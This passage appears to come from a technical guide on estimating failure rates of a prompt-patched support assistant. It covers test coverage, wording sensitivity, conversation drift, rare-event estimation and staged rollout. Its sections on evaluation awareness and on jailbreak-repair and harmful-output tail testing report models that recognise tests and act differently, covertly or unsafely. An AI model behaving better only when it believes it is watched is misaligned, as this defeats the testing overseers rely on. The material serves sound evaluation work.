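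Using beliefs about the old system as the prior for the new one can give an expected failure rate below the worst case, and the gap can grow with more testing. In one of the paper's examples, the assessor expects the old system to fail about 0.1% of the time, and the new system is certainly no worse. After 1,000 passes, this prior gives an expected failure rate about 5% below the worst case. After 100,000 passes, it gives 0.0009%, while the worst case is 0.0026%, almost three times as high.

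## When real use differs from the tests

The failure rates calculated so far apply only to the kinds of conversations that the tests represent. Suppose the company's graders read only English, so the team leaves out the 3% of conversations in other languages. If it tests 3,000 English conversations instead of 300 and none fail, the upper bound on the English failure rate drops from 1% to 0.1%, but the team still knows nothing about how the assistant behaves in Polish. Zhao warns that extra observations shrink the sampling error but can't correct an operational profile that doesn't match real use.

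### How far the failure rate can move

Let T(x) be the share of the tests that are conversations of kind x, with P(x) their share of real use and q(x) their failure probability, as before. The failure probabilities in use and in the tests then differ by

p_use − p_test = Σ [P(x) − T(x)] · q(x).

Since q(x) lies between 0 and 1, this difference is largest if the assistant always fails in the kinds of conversation that are more common in use, and never fails in the rest. The sum then equals the total variation distance d, which is the share of conversations that would have to change kind to turn one distribution into the other. So

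p_use ≤ p_test + d.

Multiplying and dividing each term by T(x) gives another bound. If r is the largest value of P(x)/T(x) for any kind of conversation, then

p_use = Σ [P(x)/T(x)] · T(x) · q(x) ≤ r · p_test.

Suppose the company tests the patched assistant when disputed charges make up one conversation in ten, and a price rise then doubles their share. Here d is 0.1 and r is 2. If the tests support a limit of 1% on the failure rate, adding d raises the limit to 11%, while multiplying by r raises it to 2%. The failure rate can reach 2%, because an assistant that fails in 10% of disputes and nowhere else would fail in 1% of conversations in the tests and 2% after the price rise.

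The distance gives the better bound when a rare kind of conversation becomes more common. If questions about gift cards go from one conversation in 10,000 to one in 200, r is 50 and the ratio bound is a useless 50%. But d is only 0.49%, so the failure rate can't exceed about 1.5%.

If a kind of conversation never appears in the tests, T(x) is zero and r has no limit. Let ε be the untested share of use, and let B be the bound for the rest, where the tests match real use. In the worst case the assistant fails in every untested conversation, so

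p_use ≤ (1 − ε) · B + ε.

The tests didn't cover 3% of the company's conversations, and all of those could contain false promises. Including them raises the upper bound on the rate of false promises from 1% to 3.97%. That allows up to nearly 2,000 false promises a day, about as many as before the patch. Further tests in English barely help because they can't bring the bound below 3%.

| Clean tests in English | Bound for English | Bound for all conversations |
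|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 4.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 3.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 3.01% |

Thirty tests in the other languages would help more than all of these. If the team splits its 5% risk equally between the two groups, 300 clean English tests give a bound of 1.22% and 30 clean tests in other languages give 11.6%. Weighted by each group's share of use, the two bounds average about 1.5%.

### What an operator can estimate

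The company can estimate ε for any gap it knows about, for example by counting the languages in its logs. It can also read P(x) for common kinds of conversation from the logs, and it knows T(x) if it drew the tests itself. Zhao suggests collecting extra data on rare but serious kinds, and using a range of plausible frequencies where the records can't support a single figure. For example, before a price rise, the company could calculate how its bound changes as disputes go from 10% to 25% of conversations.

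Estimates of d and r depend on how finely the team sorts conversations. Broad categories make both numbers look smaller than they are, because merging kinds of conversation can only hide differences. For example, disputes might stay at one in ten conversations while their subject shifts from double charges to a new subscription. A team that sorts conversations only into "routine" and "dispute" would then calculate a distance of zero. If the categories are very fine, most contain too few conversations to measure. The team also can't tell from its logs how many of next month's customers will have a problem that nobody has had yet.

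The original 300 tests all concern refunds, but most billing conversations don't. That makes ε more than half, which is too large for any of these bounds to be useful.

### Changes in the mix of tasks

The mix matters only if the assistant is better at some tasks than others. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues show how large the effect can be, using two reading tests. BoolQ asks yes-or-no questions about short passages, and RACE-H has multiple-choice questions at high-school level. GPT-4o scored 90.9% on BoolQ but only 55.2% on RACE-H. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% and 84%. The researchers then varied the assumed share of each kind of question. Simple weighting of the scores gives these results:

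| Share of RACE-H questions in use | GPT-4o answers correctly | Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 89% |
| 51.7% | 72% | 87% |
| 90% | 59% | 85% |

If most questions resemble BoolQ, users would hardly notice a difference between the models. If most resemble RACE-H, GPT-4o would make more than twice as many mistakes. The researchers chose these mixes for illustration and didn't measure how people use either model.

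The company can guard against changes in its mix of conversations by testing each kind separately. Suppose routine conversations and disputes each pass 299 random tests with no failures, enough to support a 1% limit on the failure rate for each kind. If both rates are below 1%, the overall rate is too, however a price rise changes the mix. This takes 598 tests, but a random sample of 300 conversations would contain only about 30 disputes, too few to support a limit below about 10% for disputes alone.

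### Wording and format

Two customers can ask for the same thing in different words and get different answers. Zhao extends the reliability calculation to cover this. If K(w | x) is the share of customers who phrase request x with wording w, and q(x, w) is the chance of failure with that wording, then

q(x) = Σ K(w | x) · q(x, w).

Suppose 80% of customers describe a disputed charge in full sentences, and the patched assistant fails on 0.2% of those messages. The other 20% send fragments typed on a phone, and it fails on 6% of those. The failure rate across all customers is 1.36%, but a team that writes its ten wordings in full sentences would measure 0.2%.

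In 2024, Sclar and colleagues measured this sensitivity by giving LLaMA-2-13B prompts that differed only in superficial formatting, such as spacing and capital letters. The model's accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points. Those prompts contained worked examples for the model to imitate, which few customers provide.

In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found large effects in later models too. They tried 30 different characters between the worked examples and changed nothing else. On the knowledge test MMLU, the gap between the best and worst characters was 18 to 29 points for three open models. GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with "?". The gap between the extremes of 30 trials exaggerates the usual effect, since GPT-4o averaged 69.3% with a standard deviation of 8.8 points. Making the model larger didn't help, but naming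 the separating character in the prompt did. A programmer who changes how the company's software joins documents to the prompt could cause a similar shift without changing the wording of the instructions.

Results from 2026 are more mixed. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reworded 262 questions about which person or thing to protect first and found no statistically reliable change in the behaviour of four models. Two other models had rejected any rewording that altered the meaning, so the result covers careful paraphrases and may not extend to the ways customers write.

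A model's behavior can also change when the operator rewords the system prompt. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) reports a test in which Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite judged whether 1,000 work tasks were exposed to automation. Three rewordings of the system prompt kept every definition and threshold, but the model's verdicts matched the original ones only 84% to 89% of the time. Some of the disagreement may be ordinary variation between runs. In *Read and Ignore* (2026), AI agents received no specific task. Under the original prompt, 60% of one model's runs in a school setting included a statement that it needed an instruction, compared with 0% under one rewording and 100% under another. Each wording had only about ten runs, but chance would almost never produce a split between 0% and 100%.

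Newer models' performance still depends on how a request is worded. In *AlienBench* (2026), which scores how novel a model's inventions are, GPT-6 Astra's average score ranged from 2.1 to 5.1 across six wordings of the same request, and Claude Opus 5.5's ranged from 3.8 to 6.6. Paraphrasing doesn't account for all of this spread, because one wording left out an instruction to imagine and each average came from only ten responses.

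Rerunning a test with the same prompt doesn't show how sensitive a model is to the prompt's wording. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models ranked genes from identical data under two similar prompts. For some models, each prompt gave nearly the same list every time, but the two prompts' lists had almost nothing in common. A team could therefore get the same result on a hundred runs of the refund tests and still lose the benefit of the patch when a colleague tidies up its wording.

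### Long conversations

Even if a patch never weakens, long conversations fail more often, because each reply is another chance to fail. Suppose the assistant has a 0.1% chance of making a false promise in any one reply. A scripted test with three replies then fails about 0.3% of the time, and a real conversation with twelve replies fails about 1.2% of the time. The company would therefore be well within its limit in short tests but exceed it in long conversations.

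The instruction may also become less effective as the conversation gets longer. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which Li and colleagues saw significant drift from instructions within eight rounds. They suspected that models attend less to the system prompt as other text accumulates. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) reports a test of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose system prompt told it to answer only in French while the user wrote in English. About 90% of first replies were in French, compared with 81% to 87% of later ones, and 78% of the 32 conversations stayed in French for all eight turns.

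*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models in simulated conversations of 50 turns. When the user gave a single instruction in the first message, such as "don't use any pronouns", average compliance fell by 26% between the first turn and the last. For the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, it fell by up to 12%. The average drop was 38% when the user gave three instructions at the start, and 63% when the user added them one at a time. Replacing an old instruction with a new one restored compliance to its initial level, but it then often declined faster.

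A system prompt might hold up better than these figures suggest. Canaverde and colleagues put their instructions in a user's message and left out any that models follow by default. When a conversation grew too long for a model, they kept only a sliding window of it, which could have removed the original instruction. Customer support software normally keeps the system prompt in place.

What the user says may matter more than the number of turns. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) asked seven models to develop research proposals within fixed limits, such as a budget. The system prompt told them to track the limits. On a scale from 0 to 4, compliance averaged 3.77 in a single exchange and 3.66 after six turns in which the user only said "Continue." When the user kept asking for a more novel or stronger proposal, the average fell to 3.45.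 Human raters found a violation in 7.7% of single-exchange proposals and 36.6% of those written under this pressure.

When Kruthof asked the models to restate the rules late in a conversation, they almost always could, even in conversations where they went on to break them. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, the share of conversations under pressure in which a model could restate the rules but broke or stretched one ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama-3.3-70B. Most of these were stretches rather than outright violations. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the range was 42.1% to 98.7%, so the exact rates depend heavily on the judge.

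*When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) supports the same explanation. Models scored 0.778 when they received a request in one message and 0.734 when the user added several turns that changed nothing. In conversations of the same length where the user kept revising the request, they scored 0.469.

Other studies find a decline without separating its causes. On real patients' questions in *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 for the first question to 59.0 for the third, though follow-up questions may be harder. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) held difficulty fixed, and accuracy still fell sharply within about twenty turns when the model was given the full history. Accuracy held up when the model was given a checked summary of the conversation instead. In *IHBench* (2026), which tests voice agents that follow set procedures, 24 of 26 model configurations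 got worse at their tasks as conversations went on, all except GPT Realtime 2 and GPT Realtime 1.5.

Fairly short conversations are sometimes enough to find the failures. *Pluralistic Behavior Suite* (2025) tested GPT-4o against operators' own policies in conversations of up to seven turns. Most violations had appeared by the fourth turn, and the chance of a first violation then tapered off. Early failures also tend to persist. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), models that broke a requirement in their first reply broke it again about 68% of the time at each of the next three turns.

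The company should therefore match its tests to the real distribution of conversation lengths and include customers who push back. A customer who accepts the first refusal barely tests the new line, while one who asks for the refund four times, each time with a new reason, creates conditions much closer to those in Kruthof's experiment.

### Model upgrades

A new model changes q(x) itself, so the failure rate can jump even if the conversations in use match the tests perfectly. None of the bounds for a change in the mix of conversations therefore applies.

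*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) reports tests of two prompts, one simple and one detailed with a scoring rubric, on successive versions of six model families. Each prompt asked the model to judge whether a document was relevant to a search. In every family, new versions lost some of their predecessors' abilities, and the losses were worst after major overhauls. The paper calls the idea of a "drop-in" replacement fundamentally flawed. The detailed prompt led to larger losses than the simple one in nearly every family. A prompt full of patches may be similarly vulnerable, because each patch targets the behavior of one particular model.

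A higher average score doesn't rule out such losses. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined updates within model families on six benchmarks. Updates could raise average accuracy and still break individual cases, and no single signal, such as the new model's confidence, could predict which ones. The team therefore can't use confidence scores alone to find the refund conversations at risk and has to run the tests again.

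Commey advises operators to pin a model version where the provider allows it, so that they decide when the model changes, and to rerun their tests after even a minor update. After an upgrade, the company should test the new model with and without the refund line, because the model may no longer need the line, or may follow it so literally that it refuses to confirm approved refunds.

### Tests that look like tests

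A model might also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. If every test looks artificial and no real conversation does, then ε in the coverage bound is 100%, and a test run without failures puts no upper limit on the failure rate in real use.

Models can often tell tests from real use. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites 2025 work in which frontier models distinguished transcripts of the two much better than chance. Simple classifiers could also distinguish them using a model's internal activity.

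It is harder to establish how often a model notices a test while taking it. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can search this text for remarks such as "This appears to be a test." In the experiments behind *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), such remarks were extremely rare. The paper treats that rate as a lower bound, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Researchers can also ask the model afterwards whether it was being tested, but *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that a correct answer doesn't show whether the model had recognised the test during the original task.

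Evidence on whether recognition changes behaviour is divided. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews several experiments:

- Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that stated awareness had little causal effect on the answers of open-weight reasoning models.
- Aranguri and Bloom found that models that mentioned a test tended to behave more safely. For one model, Kimi K2.5, the awareness itself raised the rate of refusals on a safety benchmark.

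Other experiments directly altered models' awareness of being tested. Schoen and colleagues added or removed passages expressing this awareness in models' reasoning, which changed how often the models took covert actions. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's stated awareness, the model became more likely to misbehave in some test scenarios that tempted it to.

A model is probably less likely to recognise a billing test as a test than an elaborate safety scenario. The same review cites evidence that models are more sensitive to safety tests than to tests of ability. But a script in which "Test Customer" demands $100.00 four times in a row looks like a test of self-restraint, and if the model is more cautious as a result, the patch will seem to work better than it does. The company can reduce this risk by building tests from real conversations, replacing customers' personal details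 but keeping their typing errors, odd amounts and account histories.

### Testing around a repaired failure

A team can also look for a mismatch by varying the old failures deliberately. Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, developed a systematic way to do this for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to help with something it should refuse. They collected 400 confirmed failures, 50 from each of eight open models. Around each one, a language model generated 29 neighbours:

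- Nineteen harmful variants kept the original intent. Ten were paraphrases, two were translations, and seven changed punctuation, spelling or capital letters.
- Five harmless requests kept the structure of the original.
- Five harmless requests reused its alarming words, for instance in a factual question.

A good repair makes the model refuse the original and its harmful variants but still answer the harmless requests. Canesse and colleagues tested four repair methods on four models. These methods change activations, the numbers a network computes while processing text, without changing the prompt. Their success rates therefore don't predict how well a system-prompt patch would do, but the testing method works for either kind of repair.

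| Repair method and model | Harmful requests refused, before and after | Harmless requests answered, before and after | Change in MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaSteer on Qwen 3B | 40% → 93% | 99% → 94% | −4.9 points |
| AdaSteer on Mistral 7B | 32% → 77% | 99% → 96% | −11.9 points |
| CAST on Llama 8B | 31% → 82% | 97% → 71% | −0.1 points |
| AST on Gemma 4B | 18% → 87% | 99% → 28% | −17.2 points |

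The CAST repair on Llama 8B hardly changed the model's MMLU score, so it would pass an ordinary check for side effects. But the model stopped answering about a quarter of the harmless requests close to the repaired failures. AdaSteer on Mistral 7B did little damage to nearby requests but caused a large loss of general knowledge. A team would need to check both nearby requests and general knowledge to catch both problems.

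Before any repair, the four models refused between 18% and 40% of the harmful requests, even though each set of variants came from a prompt known to have worked. Rewording a prompt that once caused a failure is often enough to make the failure disappear. Tests on such variants therefore need a null arm, just as replayed failures do.

The company could divide its 300 tests evenly among the 30 complaints, with ten for each. Six might be variants in which the refund has not been approved, including one in another language and one in which the customer keeps insisting. The other four could be similar but harmless requests. Two might repeat the complaint with an approved refund, which the assistant should confirm, and two might ask how long refunds usually take. Because the tests are so closely related, the company would still learn little about the overall failure rate. But it would learn whether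 the new line works beyond the exact wording of the complaints, and whether it has made the assistant evasive.

### When patches do carry over

An advocate of prompt fixes could reply that all these bounds describe the worst case. A language model treats "do not promise a refund unless the billing system has approved it" as a general rule rather than matching new messages against a list of old complaints. It can apply that rule to cases that nobody tested, so it is very unlikely to fail in every untested conversation.

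Good evidence supports this reply. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) describes an automated search for situations in which a model falls back on the wrong habit from its training. The researchers ran the search on Claude models with and without Anthropic's published system prompts. With the prompts, failure rates were far lower, and the failures the search found were harder to reproduce. The search looked for new failures while the prompts were active, so a prompt that fixed only a few old cases would have had little effect on the results. However, the prompts didn't eliminate the failures. They are also long and describe the intended behaviour in detail, so a single added line may not achieve as much.

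The most direct evidence comes from a test in which both the system prompt and the mix of tasks changed. *Scoped Verification for Reliable Long-Horizon Agentic Context Evolution under Distribution Shift* (Hsu and Lu, 2026) used a simulated telecom support agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. An automatic system updated the agent's system prompt ten times, each time after a batch of 42 tasks. Some batches had 30 tasks about picture messages, nine about mobile data and three about a loss of service. In others, the first two numbers were reversed. The total variation distance between these mixes is 50%, and the largest ratio between a task type's shares in the two mixes is 30/9, or 3.3. An agent that failed 10% of tasks under one mix could therefore fail up to 33% under the other.

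Their method, GRACE, keeps the prompt as a network of separate rules and facts. Links record which rules support others, which are special cases, and which steps come first. After each batch of conversations, the system diagnoses the failures and proposes edits. It then checks only the part of the network around each edit for contradictions and duplicates, repairs them, and rewrites just the affected passages of the prompt. A comparison version updated the prompt as ordinary text in a single pass, with an instruction to avoid conflicts and repetition.

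Hsu and Lu tested the results on 66 held-out tasks and counted a task as solved only if the agent succeeded in all three attempts. They repeated the whole process five times.

| Method | Tasks solved with the original prompt | After six updates | After ten updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 9% | 53% | 66% |
| GRACE without the search for contradictions and duplicates | 9% | 46% | 25% |
| Ordinary text updates | 9% | 22% | 19% |

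The gains from GRACE clearly carried over to tasks that hadn't influenced the prompt. Even its worst run ended at 42%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model, solved 24% with the original prompt. Upkeep seems to matter as much as the fixes, because without it (middle row) the early gains faded as the prompt accumulated rules. In a single run that Hsu and Lu followed more closely, performance on mobile data also fell under ordinary text updates when the batches shifted towards picture messages, and it never recovered. Under GRACE, it fell less and recovered.

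The comparison somewhat favors GRACE, which used about six model calls per update, while the text version used one. The version without the search used about three calls and still declined, so extra computing probably isn't the whole explanation. The experiment also covers only one model and one kind of support work.

The held-out tasks were new combinations of basic faults from the training batches, so the result is a reason to expect that a refund line that works for separate complaints about double charges and late fees will also work when a customer has both. It gives much less reason to expect the line to work for the 3% of customers who write in other languages.

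## Failures too rare for the suite, and evidence gathered after release

The company's owner can tolerate a few hundred false promises a day, but not every failure is so acceptable. Suppose the same assistant gives a customer someone else's address in one conversation out of 25,000. That happens about twice a day, yet 300 random tests have only a 1.2% chance of showing it. The team would need about 300,000 tests without a failure to support a limit of 1 in 100,000 by the zero-failure calculation. That is as many conversations as the assistant has with customers in six days. A team that can't run that many tests can make up for the missing ones with assumptions, or count real conversations after release as further tests.

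### Testing risky demands more often

Suppose the team suspects that failures are more likely on accounts that have recently changed hands, because the old owner's details may still be on file. Conversations about these accounts make up 0.2% of the total, so a random sample of 1,000 would include about two. Importance sampling lets the team test them far more often and then correct for the oversampling.

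As before, P(x) is the share of real conversations that are of kind x, T(x) is their share of the tests, and q(x) is the chance that the assistant fails in one. Multiplying and dividing by T(x) leaves the failure probability unchanged:

p = Σ P(x) · q(x) = Σ T(x) · [P(x)/T(x)] · q(x).

The right-hand side is an average over the tests, with each failure of kind x counted as P(x)/T(x) failures. After n tests, the estimate is therefore

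p̂ = (1/n) Σ [P(x_i)/T(x_i)] · F_i,

where x_i is the kind of conversation in test i, and F_i is 1 if the assistant failed and 0 if it passed.

The team runs 1,000 tests, half of them on transferred accounts. Each failure on a transferred account is weighted by 0.002/0.5 = 0.004, and each failure on any other account by 0.998/0.5 = 1.996. If the assistant discloses an address in 10 of the 500 tests on transferred accounts and in none of the others, the estimated failure rate is 10 × 0.004/1,000 = 0.004%, or two disclosures a day. The standard error is about 0.0013 percentage points. Random sampling would require about 250,000 conversations to reach the same precision.

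The upper bound improves much less than the estimate. Although the team has measured the risk it suspected, the 500 clean tests on other accounts are still consistent with a failure rate of 0.6% there, or about 300 disclosures a day.

This matters if the suspicion was incomplete. Suppose the assistant also discloses an address in one ordinary conversation out of 10,000, which adds five disclosures a day. The 500 ordinary tests miss this 95% of the time, and the team then reports about two disclosures a day instead of seven. In the other 5% of cases, the tests usually catch a single failure, which counts almost double and pushes the estimate to about 100 a day. The estimates average out to the correct figure over many rounds of testing, but the estimate from any one round is badly wrong.

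If the tests leave out a region altogether, even the average is wrong, because T(x) is zero there and the term P(x) · q(x) drops out of the sum. Suppose 1% of conversations start with notes from a phone agent, the assistant discloses an address in 0.5% of these, and the test scripts never include such notes. The estimate then misses 2.5 disclosures a day, no matter how many tests the team runs.

### Making rare replies more common

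Some failures are rare because the model seldom gives the bad reply, even when a customer sends a message that can trigger it. Testers can then sample replies from a model altered to misbehave more often. They count each bad reply as the probability that the real model would write it, divided by the probability that the altered model would. For example, a bad reply that the altered model writes once in 50 attempts and the real model once in 100,000 counts as 0.0005 failures.

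In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five open models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always took the most likely token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, it answered 74% of the requests harmfully at least once. For importance sampling, they altered the models by activation steering, which changes a network's internal activity in a chosen direction, here away from refusing. This method matched brute-force estimates like these with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to measure a probability near 1 in 10,000.

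That precision applies only to one exact wording. Angell and colleagues also had another model reword each request in 25 ordinary ways. For one request, the most harmful rewording raised Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. An operator therefore still needs a representative sample of what users write to estimate the rate of harmful answers in real use.

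An altered model can also miss some failures, because it may rarely produce the kind that the real model produces. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model, to write more secure code. They then reversed the change that training had made to the model's token probabilities, which made insecure code common again. On one task, the fine-tuned model's failure rate was about 1.2 in 10,000, but none of its failing programs appeared among those the altered model wrote. Two reweighted estimates of the rate were about 60 and 80 times too low, and their 95% intervals excluded the true rate.

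All these methods require the model's weights or its full token probabilities, which an operator who rents a model usually can't get. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model and shifts effort towards half-written replies that look likely to fail. But it judges those replies from the model's internal activity, so it needs the same access.

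### Extrapolating from near-failures

Testers who never see a failure may still be able to measure how close the model came to one. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied this in very small models with one, two or four layers. They estimated how often random text of a given type would make a particular token the model's top choice. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to establish the true probabilities, and chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs, too few for random sampling to produce the chosen token in most cases.

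One method recorded the gap between the target token's score and the highest score. It fitted a bell curve to the gaps and calculated how much of the curve lay beyond zero, where the target would have the highest score. This was barely better than guessing the same constant every time. A better method split the model's internal activity into two parts, assumed that they varied independently, and recombined them into billions of artificial cases. Importance sampling, which searched for inputs that produced the target, did better still.

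However, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that for the rarest targets the search often finds no input that works, so the estimate is zero. The independence assumption also introduces error, mainly by making rare events look too common.

Reichherzer and colleagues extrapolate along their amplification path instead. If p_M is a token's probability before fine-tuning and p_N its probability afterwards, the amplified model uses

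log p_α = log p_M + α(log p_M − log p_N) − log Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α to −1 gives the fine-tuned model, 0 gives the original, and higher values make the failure more common. Over part of this range, the logarithm of the failure rate is close to a straight line. The researchers take 1,024 replies at one amplified setting and count the failures. They get the slope from the same replies, by averaging how quickly each failing reply's log-probability changes with α. Then they extend the line back to the real model.

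Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate, even for rates as low as a few in 100,000. On the task where reweighting was 60 to 80 times too low, the line was only 1.3 times too high, but on another task the line was eight times too low. The formula doesn't require the two models to have different weights, so a team with full token probabilities could in principle compare one model with and without an addition to its prompt. Reichherzer and colleagues tested only fine-tuned models.

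### Forecasting the worst of many queries

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) forecasts how bad the worst query will be in a deployment much larger than the test. It estimates each test query's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour, and then examines how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of queries increases.

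Suppose that among 1,000 test queries, the top 1% have an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and the top 0.1% at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds. If it keeps shrinking by that factor with every tenfold increase in queries, the worst query in 10,000 will have a probability of about 10^(−2.67), or 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 10^(−1.78), or 1.7%. In the general form, S(ψ) is the share of queries with a score above ψ = −log(−log p), and for high scores

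log S(ψ) = aψ + b.

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line. The form comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

They tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both. They used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast the worst case among 90,000. The average error over all settings was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts missed by much more than a factor of ten. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

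Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out every other way of giving the same instructions. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

Another experiment is closer to prompt patching because the random input was the system prompt. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. They then forecast how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet would be, under the worst prompt, to answer a multiple-choice question with a misaligned option, such as one that increased its own power. The forecast probabilities were off by 0.05 on average, but by 0.14 on the questions where a team would most need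 a forecast, those where no tested prompt had made the misaligned option the more likely one.

A newer approach changes the model to make its risk easier to forecast. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) fits a line to a model's risk scores on a few tasks, then trains the model so that its scores on a larger set fall closer to the line.

Every method here substitutes an assumption for the failures that nobody has seen.

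| Method | What has to be true | Likely error if it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting risky demands | The team knows how common each kind is and tests every kind that fails | Usually too low |
| Reweighting replies from a steered model (Angell and colleagues) | The steered model often writes the failures that the real one writes | Usually too low, sometimes far too high |
| Extending a line from an amplified model (Reichherzer and colleagues) | The logarithm of the failure rate stays on the line | Either direction |
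| Recombining internal activity (Wu and Hilton) | The two parts vary independently | Mostly too high |
| Forecasting the worst query (Jones and colleagues) | The pattern continues beyond the test, and later queries come from the same distribution | Either direction |

### Why a fruitless search gives no rate

A team might instead hire attackers to try to make the assistant disclose an address. If none of 10,000 attempts succeeds, the zero-failure formula gives a limit of 0.03%, but that limit doesn't apply to how often the assistant will disclose an address to customers. The attackers chose their messages, and nobody knows how often customers send similar ones, so the team lacks the ratio P(x)/T(x) it needs to turn the attempts into a rate.

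Suppose the assistant discloses a stranger's address whenever an invoice number ends in 00, which happens in 1% of conversations. The attackers try 10,000 clever wordings, all with the same test invoice, and find nothing, while the failure affects 500 customers a day. A random sample of 300 real conversations would have had a 95% chance of catching the failure.

Finding a failure by search doesn't show how often it occurs. Jones and colleagues point out that an optimiser can find failures too rare to occur in practice, and can miss common ones by searching the wrong kind of input or getting stuck. Wu and Hilton note that testers can turn any attack method into importance sampling, and so estimate the failure rate, if they can calculate the required probability ratios. That is possible when a program generates the attacks from known probabilities, but rarely when people write them. OpenAI's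 *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on its deliberately difficult prompts don't represent average use, and that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

### Release as further testing

After release, the conversations come from real use. If the company gives the new prompt to a random 1% of its 50,000 daily conversations, it collects 500 a day, or 3,500 in a week. If it grades them all and finds no disclosure, the upper bound on the disclosure rate is 0.086%, or 43 disclosures a day at full release. If it grades only a random tenth and finds none, it has 350 results and a bound of 0.85%, or about 430 a day. That is only slightly lower than the bound of about 1% it could have obtained from 300 tests without a disclosure before release.

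An imperfect grader that reads everything can therefore be more useful than a perfect one that reads a tenth. After a week with no disclosures found, an automatic grader that catches 80% of them gives a bound of 0.107%, and one that catches half gives 0.17%. People can check what the grader flags, but its catch rate is hard to estimate for a failure this rare.

A small rollout also limits the damage. If the new line causes a disclosure in one conversation out of 1,000, it affects about three or four customers in the first week instead of 350. The other 99% of conversations stay on the old prompt and serve as a control group during the same hours.

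Restricted use can reveal failures that no one thought to test for. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI describes giving a model built for long tasks to a limited group of its own staff. The model failed in ways that the existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from those failures and added monitoring of whole task records before restoring limited access. Anthropic's promise of gradual releases for riskier Claude Code changes follows the same reasoning.

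### Watching the results every day

Teams check results throughout a rollout, and repeated checks make an ordinary 95% bound unreliable, just as they do before release. A confidence sequence avoids this problem by giving a new bound after every conversation, with at least a 95% chance that all the bounds hold at once. This guarantee applies however often the team checks the results and whenever it decides to stop.

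One way to build it is to run the bets behind e-values against every possible failure rate at the same time. To bet against a rate r, the team divides a stake of 1 evenly among alternative rates s from 0 to 1%. Each part grows by (1 − s)/(1 − r) after a pass and by s/r after a failure. After n conversations with k failures, the total stake is

M(r) = ∫ 100 · s^k (1 − s)^(n−k) ds / [r^k (1 − r)^(n−k)],

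with the integral running from s = 0 to s = 0.01. The team rules out every r whose stake has reached 20, and the highest rate left is the upper bound. The bet against the true rate is fair, so that rate has at most a 5% chance of ever being excluded.

| Time at a 1% rollout | Conversations graded | Failures | Ordinary bound for one planned look | Confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 500 | 0 | 0.60% | 0.92% |
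| 1 week | 3,500 | 0 | 0.086% | 0.19% |
| 4 weeks | 14,000 | 0 | 0.021% | 0.057% |
| 4 weeks | 14,000 | 1 | 0.034% | 0.073% |

Allowing for daily checks makes the bound about one and a half to three times as high. The team must fix the range of alternatives in advance, and the guarantee assumes that the failure rate stays constant. If the rate rises in the fourth week, the three good weeks before it will partly hide the increase, so a team that also wants an alarm should track recent results separately.

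### Rates predicted before release and seen afterwards

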